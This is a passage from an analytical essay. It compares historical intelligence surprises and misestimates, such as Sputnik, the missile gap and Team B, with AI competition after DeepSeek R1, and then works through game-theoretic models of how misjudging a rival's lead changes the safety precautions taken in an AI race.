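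The public had not expected Sputnik's launch. A US Information Agency analysis from two weeks later, which NASA has republished, found that American prestige had suffered a severe blow and that allies were worried about the military balance. President Dwight Eisenhower said on 9 October that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, think the record supports him, but many people at the time didn't believe him.

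Eisenhower stayed calm, but the United States still responded on a large scale. Within a year of Sputnik's launch, Congress passed laws that created NASA, the civilian space agency, and funded science and language teaching. The Pentagon also set up a new agency for advanced research. Fears about Soviet rockets fed the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. There is no sign that Eisenhower considered responding to the satellite with force.

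Sputnik fits the surprise argument poorly, because the people who controlled the armed forces were not surprised. Eisenhower had good reasons to be calm, but secrecy kept him from sharing many of them. The episode suggests that accurate intelligence may prevent panic in the White House but not in Congress or the newspapers. The same problem could arise with AI. A government that knew from its spies what a rival's next model could do would still have to deal with voters, investors and legislators who learned about it on the day of release.

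Sputnik also shows that a strong response isn't always dangerous. Schools and a civilian space programme did not threaten the Soviet Union the way a larger bomber force would have. Even if leaders respond too strongly, they won't necessarily respond with weapons, and spending money on their own country's science is one of their most likely responses.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025. R1 did well on the same kinds of mathematics and programming problems as a model that OpenAI had released four months earlier. When the United States first restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, some experts thought American AI was three years or more ahead, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). R1 upset expectations like these, which were looser than the CIA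 estimate that the Soviet test disproved. No American agency had published an estimate that R1 clearly disproved.

As with the Soviet bomb, there had been signs. DeepSeek showed a preview of its reasoning model, R1, in November 2024. In December it published the model that R1 was built on and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, far below what American companies were thought to spend. Few people outside the industry paid attention. Even after R1's release, the markets took a week to react. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors worried that cheaper training would mean fewer chip sales.

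The intelligence agencies may have missed it too. AI Frontiers quotes a report in the security publication The Cipher Brief, which inferred from senior officials' public statements of surprise that the agencies had done only initial research on DeepSeek and had given no warning. But officials who had ignored a warning might also have said they were surprised.

President Donald Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, but added that cheaper methods could be good for American companies. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised the model and promised to bring forward some of his company's releases. In the next two weeks Alphabet and Amazon announced that they would spend about $75 billion and $100 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI. But their spending was already rising before R1, and they would probably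 have increased it anyway.

The government's response was modest compared with 1950. Several states and federal agencies banned DeepSeek's app from official devices, and in April the administration restricted sales of one of Nvidia's chips to China. No American official publicly proposed using force. Hendrycks and colleagues published their plan for deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage in March, weeks after R1, but they based it on the danger of a future superintelligence, not on anything DeepSeek had built.

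People soon argued that R1 should not have been such a surprise. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote within days that DeepSeek's underlying model came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost that roughly fit the general decline in training costs. He argued that observers who had followed that trend should have expected some company to produce such a model, and that the news was that the company was Chinese. Amodei runs a competitor and favours strict export controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement.

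Much of the disagreement was about the cost. The $5.6 million covered the final training run but not DeepSeek's chips, salaries or earlier experiments, and many newspaper readers took it for the price of the whole project. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, the low cost partly reflected work OpenAI had already paid for. Nvidia's shares recovered within months and later reached new highs, which suggests that investors decided they had overreacted. Investors can reverse a mistaken sale by buying the shares back, but a government that bombed a data centre in a similar overreaction could not undo the attack.

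### The releases of 2026

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Alibaba previewed a new Qwen model. On 22 July, Chow reported in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" for the first time, and that many people in Washington were surprised. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the competition at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told him, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

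The debate that followed was about how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get other countries to use American AI. These are questions about trade and technology policy, and none concerns an attack on China or even a military build-up.

The first impression of Kimi K3 did not last. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world in July, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, but ninth by mid-September, because American companies had released new models in the meantime. UK AISI's cyber tests and Ahmed's November warning of a nine-month lag also pointed to a gap of months, not weeks. A government that made a drastic decision in July because it believed the lead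 was down to weeks would have relied on an estimate that looked doubtful by the autumn.

On 13 September that year, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, voiced his own alarm about AI in an article that named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. He warned that such models made it easier to find security flaws and turn them into weapons, and that some countries and groups could now carry out complex hacking tasks. He also worried about deepfakes and threats to China's political system. ABC News reports that other Chinese leaders wanted faster AI development and technological self-reliance, but also limits on the risks and a global framework for governing AI.

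Chen did not say that Beijing had underestimated the American models, so his article is evidence of alarm more than of surprise. A minister whose job is to look for threats would also be expected to sound alarmed. Still, the Chinese response resembles the American response to R1 in that officials wanted to catch up, defend their networks and depend less on the rival. Xi Jinping was still expected to visit Washington that month as planned.

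### How much weight the cases can bear

None of these surprises led the surprised government to attack. They led to spending, reorganization and, after 1949, some talk of preventive war, which the president rejected. This counts against the strongest form of the argument, but three main cases are too few to show that the risk is small. Even if one surprise in three led to war, there would be about a 30 percent chance that three in a row would not (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔). All three also happened to the United States, which was still ahead of its rival overall each time. A weaker state that found it was further behind than it thought might feel more desperate.

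Where governments did overreact, the damage came from an overestimate. The Air Force's figures of October 1949 and the missile gap both overstated Soviet forces. It is hard to tell whether earlier underestimates were to blame. The underestimate of the Soviet bomb may have caused the Air Force's overestimate, in which case a better estimate in 1948 would have prevented both errors. But an overestimate also followed Sputnik, which the CIA had predicted correctly. Fear of a rival's new weapon can be enough to inflate an estimate, even without an earlier error.

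### If AI leaves less time

The strongest reason to doubt these precedents is that they unfolded slowly. The Soviet Union needed more than two years after its first test to build even a handful of usable bombs, and in early 1950 the National Security Council could plan for a danger in 1954. The council's review took just over two months, about as long as Kimi K3 took to fall from third place to ninth. A country can also use an AI model as soon as it is trained, in as many copies as the available computers can run, whereas a bomb design still needs factories and aircraft. AI Frontiers points out that if AI advances in sudden spurts, a rival could make a breakthrough and use it before anyone had confirmed it. A government that suspected such a breakthrough would have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking based on the information it had.

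Speed also helps the side that has been surprised. American companies overtook Kimi K3 within weeks, while the United States could do nothing to get its nuclear monopoly back. Armed forces also take much longer to adopt a model than its developers take to release it, since they have to test it, connect it to their own systems and train people to use it. A surprising release may still take a year or more to change the military balance, unless it brings a capability that works at once, such as finding flaws in a rival's networks.

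Having less time can also make an attack less tempting, because the attack may come too late. Suppose a government needs two years to build a defence against a rival's future AI and one month to prepare to sabotage that AI. If it believes the rival is three years from a decisive advantage, it can build the defence. The danger comes if it believes the rival is between one month and two years away, because sabotage is then the only one of the two that could work in time. If it believes the rival is a week away, sabotage would come too late.

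An underestimate makes it more likely that a government will find itself in that range. With an accurate estimate, it could have started on the defence three years ahead, but instead it learns of the threat when only six months are left. By the time of the discoveries in 1949 and 2025, the Soviet Union had already built its bomb and DeepSeek had already released R1, so neither case tests what a government would do if it learned that a rival was much closer than expected to a decisive AI system but had not yet finished it. An overestimate could create the same pressure without a real threat, since a government that wrongly believes its rival is six months away faces the same choice as one that is right.

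## Overestimates and arms build-ups

A government that overestimates a rival is more likely to build weapons than to attack. The argument that overestimates lead to conflict therefore usually depends on an arms race. State A wrongly believes that state B is ahead and builds up its forces. B sees A's new weapons and builds more of its own. A's analysts then count B's new weapons and conclude they were right to worry. By this point the fear is justified, and nobody has much reason to check the estimate that started it.

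According to Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, American analysts during the Cold War treated Soviet forces as a fixed quantity. They hardly ever asked whether American weapons, or their own estimates, might affect what the Soviet Union built. They also thought an underestimate was the worse mistake, because it could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. But if A's extra insurance makes B arm, it may leave A less safe.

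For the argument to hold in a particular case, the estimate must have been too high, A must have built weapons because of it, and B must have responded to those weapons. Historians can now check many of the estimates against what the rival had, but they have much more trouble working out why each side built what it did.

### The fear of a German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled to Britain and the United States feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. They had good reason to fear this, because Germany had some of the world's best physicists and controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia. The United States eventually spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project to build its own bomb. But the German army had decided in early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The German effort shrank to reactor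 research and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

In November 1944, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, working for the Allies, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of getting one soon. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left the Allied bomb project because its original purpose had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, later recalled that they had never worked harder to speed up the bomb than after Germany surrendered. They tested it in July 1945, ten weeks after the surrender. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) partly attributes the project's preference for speed over safety to uncertainty about German progress. It also cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project went on taking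 unnecessary risks once Germany was clearly losing.

By then the project had other justifications. The United States was still at war with Japan, it had already spent most of the money, and General Groves was thinking about the Soviet Union. An overestimate can therefore start a weapons programme that continues after its leaders have recognized the mistake.

The case fits the rest of the argument less well, because Germany did not respond to the American programme. The Soviet Union did, and Stalin greatly expanded a small bomb project after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. The exaggerated fear of Germany thus contributed to an arms race with the Soviet Union. That fear may not have been necessary, because once physicists knew that a bomb was possible, the United States might have built one anyway, although probably not by 1945.

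### The bomber gap

In July 1955, American air attachés watched 28 of the Soviet Union's new Bison bombers fly at an air show near Moscow. In a chapter of Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan explains how Air Force intelligence used this sighting to forecast Bison production. It assumed that about twice as many Bisons existed as had flown. It then estimated the floor space of the Moscow factory that made them, and assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that its workers would become more efficient, and that a second factory would open.

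The analysts' most important assumption was that the Soviet Union meant to attack a long list of American targets. They calculated that this would take about 500 bombers, so a forecast near that number seemed reasonable. Between 1955 and 1957 the official projections reached 700 to 800 heavy bombers. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 that it used as tankers.

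CIA economists found the mistake by studying the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force's forecast depended on batches of ten. The Air Force replied that the economists had seen too few aircraft to be sure. By 1958, photographs from U-2 spy planes had helped the CIA win the argument.

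In the meantime Congress had given the Air Force over $900 million more than President Eisenhower requested for 1957, largely to build B-52 bombers faster. The Soviet Union concentrated on missiles, which its engineers had been developing since soon after the Second World War, instead of responding with a similar bomber fleet. The bomber gap is therefore good evidence that an overestimate can make a state buy weapons, but not that its rival will do the same.

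### The missile gap

Kaplan argues that the Air Force never gave up its belief about Soviet aims and replaced the bombers in its forecast with missiles. In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, analysts predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) within about five years, the same number an earlier forecast had given for bombers. Garthoff puts more weight on panic. Until March 1957, he writes, analysts had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After Sputnik and the first Soviet ICBM test, they changed their estimate to 1958 or 1959.

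The agencies issued their joint forecasts in secret National Intelligence Estimates, where any agency that disagreed could record its own figure. The table shows how many Soviet ICBM launchers they expected in mid-1961, except for the last estimate, which is from September and covers that month.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | No separate figure | No separate figure |
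| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the main range |
| August 1960 | Between the services' figures | About 200 | About 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Dissented in favour of a higher figure | No separate figure |
| Launchers in mid-1961, as later counted | 4 | | |

As in 1949, the Air Force stood to gain funding from a high estimate of the Soviet threat. The Army's and Navy's forecasts were much more accurate, but both services competed with the Air Force for money, which gave them their own reasons to prefer a low figure. Bird and Bird note that little evidence supported any of the forecasts.

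The first Soviet ICBM, which American analysts called the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous support facilities and used a fuel that crews could not leave in the missile for long. Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a better design. The analysts did not know this, but they noticed that Soviet engineers had almost stopped testing ICBMs for part of 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy took this as a sign of technical trouble, while the Air Force thought it meant the missile already worked and deployment was under way.

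No one had found operational missiles outside the test range either. According to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), analysts decided they could not treat a lack of evidence for deployment as evidence that no missiles had been deployed. This was reasonable while they could not see most of the Soviet Union, but it meant that failed searches could not lower the forecast by much.

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains that until January 1960, officials reported how many missiles the Soviet Union could build. In the public debate, critics made matters worse by comparing this with how many the United States planned to build. When Defense Secretary Thomas Gates switched to reporting how many the Soviet Union probably would build, senators suspected him of changing the method to make the gap disappear.

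Most of the evidence that disproved the missile gap came from satellites. In August 1960 a Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights over the country. But to show that the Soviet Union had few missiles, analysts needed pictures of almost everywhere it might have put them. By the summer of 1961 they had enough to rule out many suspected launch sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, had also told them that spring that the gap was a hoax. In September all the agencies except the Air Force agreed on a new estimate of 10 to 25 launchers. The historian Dwayne Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, dates the definitive proof slightly later, to a satellite mission in late 1961 that showed no missiles in unexplored parts of Siberia.

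### What the United States built

According to the Arms Control Association, the United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap. The first American ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one. John F. Kennedy nevertheless campaigned for president on the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. In early 1961, when estimates of Soviet missiles were still far too high, he sped up work on the Minuteman ICBM and the Polaris submarine.

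Kennedy did not reverse course when the estimate of Soviet missiles fell. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines, well above what Eisenhower had ordered. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) attributes the size of the force largely to bargaining in Washington. The Air Force wanted many more missiles, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara doubted that Congress would accept many fewer. The overestimate had helped create that pressure, but it was not the only cause. The Soviet Union really was developing ICBMs, and American bombers on open airfields were becoming easier to destroy, so a president with perfect intelligence would still have ordered missiles, though perhaps not as many.

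### Khrushchev's bluff and the Cuban crisis

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the overestimate. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in two papers that year. He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

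Fearon's account of bargaining would predict that a weak state will exaggerate its strength, as Khrushchev did with his missile force. He hoped to discourage an attack and to get concessions, especially over Berlin. But a boast that frightens a rival can also persuade it to arm. Khrushchev's claims helped American politicians make the case for building more American missiles, which left him further behind.

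In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, publicly exposed the bluff. He said the United States could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. Seven months later Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but hundreds of shorter-range ones that could hit American cities from Cuba. By McNamara's later count, the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads at the time, and the Soviet Union had about 300.

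In December 1960, Air Force intelligence warned of a critical 24 months in which Soviet leaders might use their missile advantage to force the United States to back down. The Cuban missile crisis came within that period, in October 1962, but Garthoff attributes it to Soviet weakness. On this reading, the overestimate of Soviet missiles helped cause the crisis, because it contributed to a large American build-up that made Khrushchev desperate for a quick way to catch up.

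Historians disagree about whether the nuclear balance was Khrushchev's main reason for putting missiles in Cuba. The United States had sponsored a failed invasion of the island in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro, and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he had mainly wanted to protect Castro. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives for *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), take that motive seriously. Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow, in the second edition of *Essence of Decision* (1999), also emphasize Berlin, where missiles in Cuba could have given Khrushchev more leverage. Khrushchev could have had all of these motives, and he mentioned the balance of power himself.

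Even if the nuclear balance was the decisive reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, the American overestimate of Soviet missiles caused only part of the imbalance. The American advantage in 1962 still rested heavily on bombers, and most of Kennedy's extra missiles were not yet in service. Without the mistaken belief in a missile gap, Khrushchev would still have been behind, though by somewhat less, and he might have sent the missiles anyway.

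The Soviet Union did build up after Cuba, from 209 operational ICBM launchers in the mid-1960s to 1,450 in 1971, the number the Air Force had once predicted for 1966. This looks like the last step of the arms-race argument, in which the feared build-up finally happens, and Cuba may well have strengthened Soviet leaders' determination never to be so weak again. But the United States stopped adding ICBM launchers in 1967 and the Soviet Union did not, so the Soviet Union was not just matching each year's American additions. It might have been catching up late, or its leaders might have wanted a large force regardless of what Washington did.

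### Forecasts that became too low

By the time the Soviet build-up came, American analysts had gone from overestimating Soviet forces to underestimating them. In October 1964 US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers in mid-1970, but it had 1,371. James Schlesinger, a future defense secretary, complained in 1968 that American views of the Soviets had swung wildly over the previous two decades, from brutes who understood only force to enthusiastic partners in détente, the easing of Cold War tensions, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024).

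In 1974 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter used underestimates of Soviet forces to challenge the idea that overestimates drove the arms race. He compared the long-range forecasts of Soviet strategic missiles and bombers that defense secretaries gave Congress between 1962 and 1972 with later counts. Most of the 51 forecasts were ranges. The low end never exceeded the true number, the midpoint exceeded it only twice, and the high end reached it only nine times. Wohlstetter presented the evidence again and replied to his critics in a 1976 essay that appears in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009).

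The political scientist Michael Nacht replied that forecasts of the total number of missiles had become more accurate. Wohlstetter answered with a hypothetical analyst who predicts every year that a rival will add 10 missiles, when it actually adds 100. In the first year he predicts 10 missiles and the rival has 100, so his forecast is 10 percent of the true total. In the tenth year the rival already has 900, so he predicts 910 against a true total of 1,000. His forecast is now 91 percent of the total, although he still predicts only 10 of the 100 new missiles. When Wohlstetter looked only at new ICBM launchers, the typical forecast was about a third of the true number, and the forecasts became worse over time.

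He thought that embarrassment over the missile gap was part of the reason analysts later underestimated Soviet missiles. In January 1964 McNamara reminded Congress that analysts had consistently overestimated Soviet ICBMs, but the midpoint of his own forecast for 1967 turned out to be 120 launchers too low. The Air Force still expected more missiles than the other agencies did, but it also lowered its forecasts, and by the autumn of 1967 it had joined the consensus. Embarrassment doesn't explain everything, because the error persisted for years while satellites photographed new silos. Analysts also filled gaps in the evidence with a theory about Soviet intentions. They had assumed in the 1950s that the Soviet Union wanted to destroy as much as possible, but in the 1960s they assumed it wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, as many Americans thought it should.

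### How much Wohlstetter's count proves

Two other critics, Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, accused Wohlstetter of attacking a straw man, saying that serious analysts did not believe Americans always overestimated the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter replied with a list of quotations, including one in which Stone had used the word "invariably". A writer in The New York Review of Books argued that Soviet threats had rarely exceeded the official worst case, but this was wrong for the missiles and bombers in Wohlstetter's sample.

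His critics have a better objection to his choice of sample. He started in 1962, just after the bomber and missile gaps, so his figures cannot rule out that overestimates contributed to the earlier build-up. He also counted only missiles and bombers, so he left out defences. Garthoff writes that in the late 1960s, American estimates allowed for as many as 7,000 Soviet anti-missile launchers. The Soviet Union deployed such defences only around Moscow, and a treaty later limited it to 100 launchers. Fear of a large Soviet defence was one reason the United States put several warheads on each of its missiles, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. So while the United States was underestimating the number of Soviet missiles, its overestimate of Soviet defences helped drive a new round of competition.

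Estimates had been similarly mixed during the missile gap. In February 1960 analysts expected far too many Soviet ICBMs, but they also thought the Soviet Union would level off at 250 launchers for missiles that could hit Europe but not the United States. It eventually had 709. The analysts had assumed that Soviet planners cared most about the weapons that worried Americans.

Wohlstetter also maintains that American spending on strategic forces fell during the period, which counts against the arms-race argument because a country in a race would be expected to spend more. He also observes that an overestimate can discourage a build-up, since a government may decide not to build weapons if it believes its rival can easily counter them. McNamara, for example, opposed a large missile defence mainly because he expected the Soviet Union to overcome it by building more missiles.

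Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, partly agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" was misleading, but did not think it unreasonable to see one. The United States and the Soviet Union each treated the other as its main adversary and followed its weapons programmes closely. They could respond to each other without matching spending every year, so a fall in the American budget does not prove that the Soviet Union was acting independently.

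### Team B

Garthoff argues that the low forecasts of the 1960s led to new alarm in the 1970s, when analysts saw how many missiles the Soviet Union had built. They reconsidered what Soviet leaders wanted, and many people outside the agencies concluded that the CIA had been complacent. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts examine the evidence and write competing estimates. The best-known panel, known as Team B, studied Soviet strategic aims under the historian Richard Pipes. Its members included Paul Nitze, who had overseen the writing of *NSC 68* in 1950.

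Team B concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the CIA had missed this by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The criticism had some merit, since that assumption had caused many of the low forecasts. But several of Team B's judgements were much too high. It predicted that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it had. It also suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed a new way of detecting submarines without listening for them, though it had found no evidence of one. Analysts in 1960 had reasoned in much the same way about Soviet ICBMs they could not find.

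Other forecasts from the period were also too high. The United States had about 2,200 ICBM warheads in the mid-1970s, and the Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some projections said the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. It declared about 6,600 in 1990. Nitze feared that Soviet missiles could soon destroy all the Minuteman missiles in their silos. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought an American president might then have to back down in a crisis, as Khrushchev had over Cuba.

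*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* attributes the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s largely to this fear. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 also contributed, and Team B's influence is hard to separate from that of politicians who already agreed with it. Analysts had predicted too many missiles around 1960, too few later in the 1960s, and too many warheads in the 1970s. In each of the last two periods, they or their critics were partly reacting to the previous mistake, so the missile gap was one cause of the underestimate in the 1960s, which may in turn have been one cause of the overestimate in the 1970s.

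### Do arms races lead to war?

The United States and the Soviet Union competed for four decades without fighting each other directly, but one case is weak evidence about arms races in general. *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), by the political scientist Michael Wallace, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965 and checked whether both sides had been rapidly increasing their military spending beforehand. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

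The contrast Wallace found depended heavily on how he counted. He divided the two world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of countries, so a few large conflicts accounted for most of his wars. Paul Diehl combined such cases and measured build-ups differently in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983). He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and that 10 of his 13 wars had no mutual build-up before them.

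Later studies mostly found a link, though a weaker one than Wallace's. Susan Sample concluded in 1997 that disputes were more likely to become wars after a mutual build-up. In later work she found this pattern among major powers before the Second World War but not after it. Nuclear weapons may explain the change. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided one weakness of the earlier research, which had started with disputes and looked backwards for arms races. They first identified arms races between rival states and then checked what followed. They found that both disputes and wars were more common after arms races.

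Such a link does not prove that the weapons caused the wars. Two states that claim the same province may arm because they expect to fight over it. If they then go to war, the dispute caused both the arms race and the war, and fewer weapons might not have prevented the fighting. Rider, Diehl and Michael Findley found in 2011 that arms races tend to occur in long-running rivalries, where war may be more likely anyway. Researchers can compare states with similar rivalries, but they cannot measure everything that makes leaders expect a war. Some build-ups may also have prevented wars by making an attack look hopeless.

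Charles Glaser, in *The Causes and Consequences of Arms Races* (2000), suggests a way to separate these possibilities. If a state faces a real threat and arming is its best response, the danger comes mainly from the threat, and the arms race is a symptom. If the state arms more than it needs to, as when it overestimates its rival, the build-up itself may create hostility and make war more likely. To find out whether build-ups based on overestimates lead to war more often, researchers would need to know what each government privately believed about its rival and how wrong it was. Historians have that information for the United States during much of the Cold War, but for few of the other arms races in these studies.

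## How beliefs about a rival change the care taken in a race

Overestimating a rival can change how carefully a state builds a technology, as well as how much of it the state builds. A developer that thinks its rival is close behind may skip tests or put off security work to stay ahead. Fear of a German bomb encouraged the Manhattan Project to do the same. This raises the risk of an accident, such as an AI system that its developers cannot control, but a belief that makes an accident more likely may have no effect on the risk of war.

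### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

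A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win with any safety below s − Δ. Winning is worth just under s − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The rival gains by undercutting the leader only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

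At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.5 chooses a safety of 0.5, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead is enough for total safety. With three or more teams, the leader has to consider only its lead over the second-place team.

### When the leader misjudges its lead

The example below extends Armstrong and colleagues' model to a leader that is wrong about its lead. They did not study teams with mistaken beliefs, so the figures are not from their paper. In the example, the rival knows the true lead and can see how much safety the leader has chosen. Enmity is 1 and the true lead is 0.5, so a leader with correct beliefs would face a 50 percent chance of disaster.

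If the leader overestimates its rival and believes its lead is only 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2. It still wins, because the rival could not catch up even if it took no precautions, but the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

If the leader underestimates its rival and believes the lead is 0.8, it chooses a safety level of 0.8. The true lead is only 0.5, so the rival can win with any safety level below 0.3 (0.8 minus 0.5). The rival chooses a level just under 0.3 and wins, with about a 70 percent chance of disaster.

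With these numbers, the overestimate is more dangerous for the world, while the underestimate is worse for the leader, which loses the race. But whether the overestimate is more dangerous for the world depends on the size of the error.

| Error in the believed lead | Chance of disaster if the leader overestimates its rival | Chance of disaster if the leader underestimates its rival |
|---|---|---|
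| None | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% | About 90% |
| 0.25 | 75% | About 75% |
| 0.3 | 80% | About 70% |
| 0.4 | 90% | About 60% |

Underestimating and overestimating a rival are equally dangerous when the error is half the size of the leader's true lead. When the error is smaller, underestimating is worse. A leader that slightly underestimates its rival is a little too relaxed, which gives the rival a chance to win only if it abandons nearly all its precautions. If the leader is far too relaxed, the rival can win while still being fairly careful.

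Enmity matters even more. Between moderately hostile rivals, with enmity at 0.5 instead of 1, only overestimating the rival is dangerous. A leader with correct beliefs chooses total safety. A leader that underestimates its rival and believes its lead is 0.8 does the same, and the rival gains nothing by choosing less safety. But a leader that overestimates its rival and believes its lead is 0.2 chooses a safety of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

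The result also changes if the rival shares the leader's mistake. At an enmity of 1, a rival that also believes the lead is 0.8 thinks it cannot win. If it therefore stops cutting corners and keeps its safety above 0.3, the leader wins with only a 20 percent chance of disaster, which is better than if both had known the truth.

A laggard's errors about the leader can also affect how careful it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models the same kind of race. In that model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so it might be more careful if it overestimated the leader. But between bitter rivals, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous, probably because a laggard that expects to lose has little reason to be careful. Overestimating the leader could then make the laggard more reckless.

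### Whether it helps to know more

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races that differ in how much the teams know. Their formulas give the following average chances of disaster in a two-team race, depending on how widely capability can vary. When the range is wide, skill matters more than cutting corners.

| Range of capability | Enmity | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
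|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest in every case when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help them win. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, so the race is most dangerous when both are weak. When both teams know each other's capability as well, the race is dangerous whenever they are close in capability, whether they are weak or strong.

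These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the published version of their work on information hazards. The higher a number m, which they call decisiveness, the less luck matters. If one state's performance is ahead of the other's by k, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and over 99 percent when m is 50.

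Luck usually makes a race safer, because states have less reason to give up precautions for an advantage that may not decide the outcome. It also affects whether openness reduces risk. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. The first effect is stronger in a less decisive race, so openness lowers the average risk there, but the second is stronger in a highly decisive race between hostile states. With the values Emery-Xu and colleagues chose for their main simulation, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once m rises above about 6.

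Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as the technology gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States greatly increased its spending. AI may have gone through a similar change. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues could cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that these companies believed they could be close to automating AI research.

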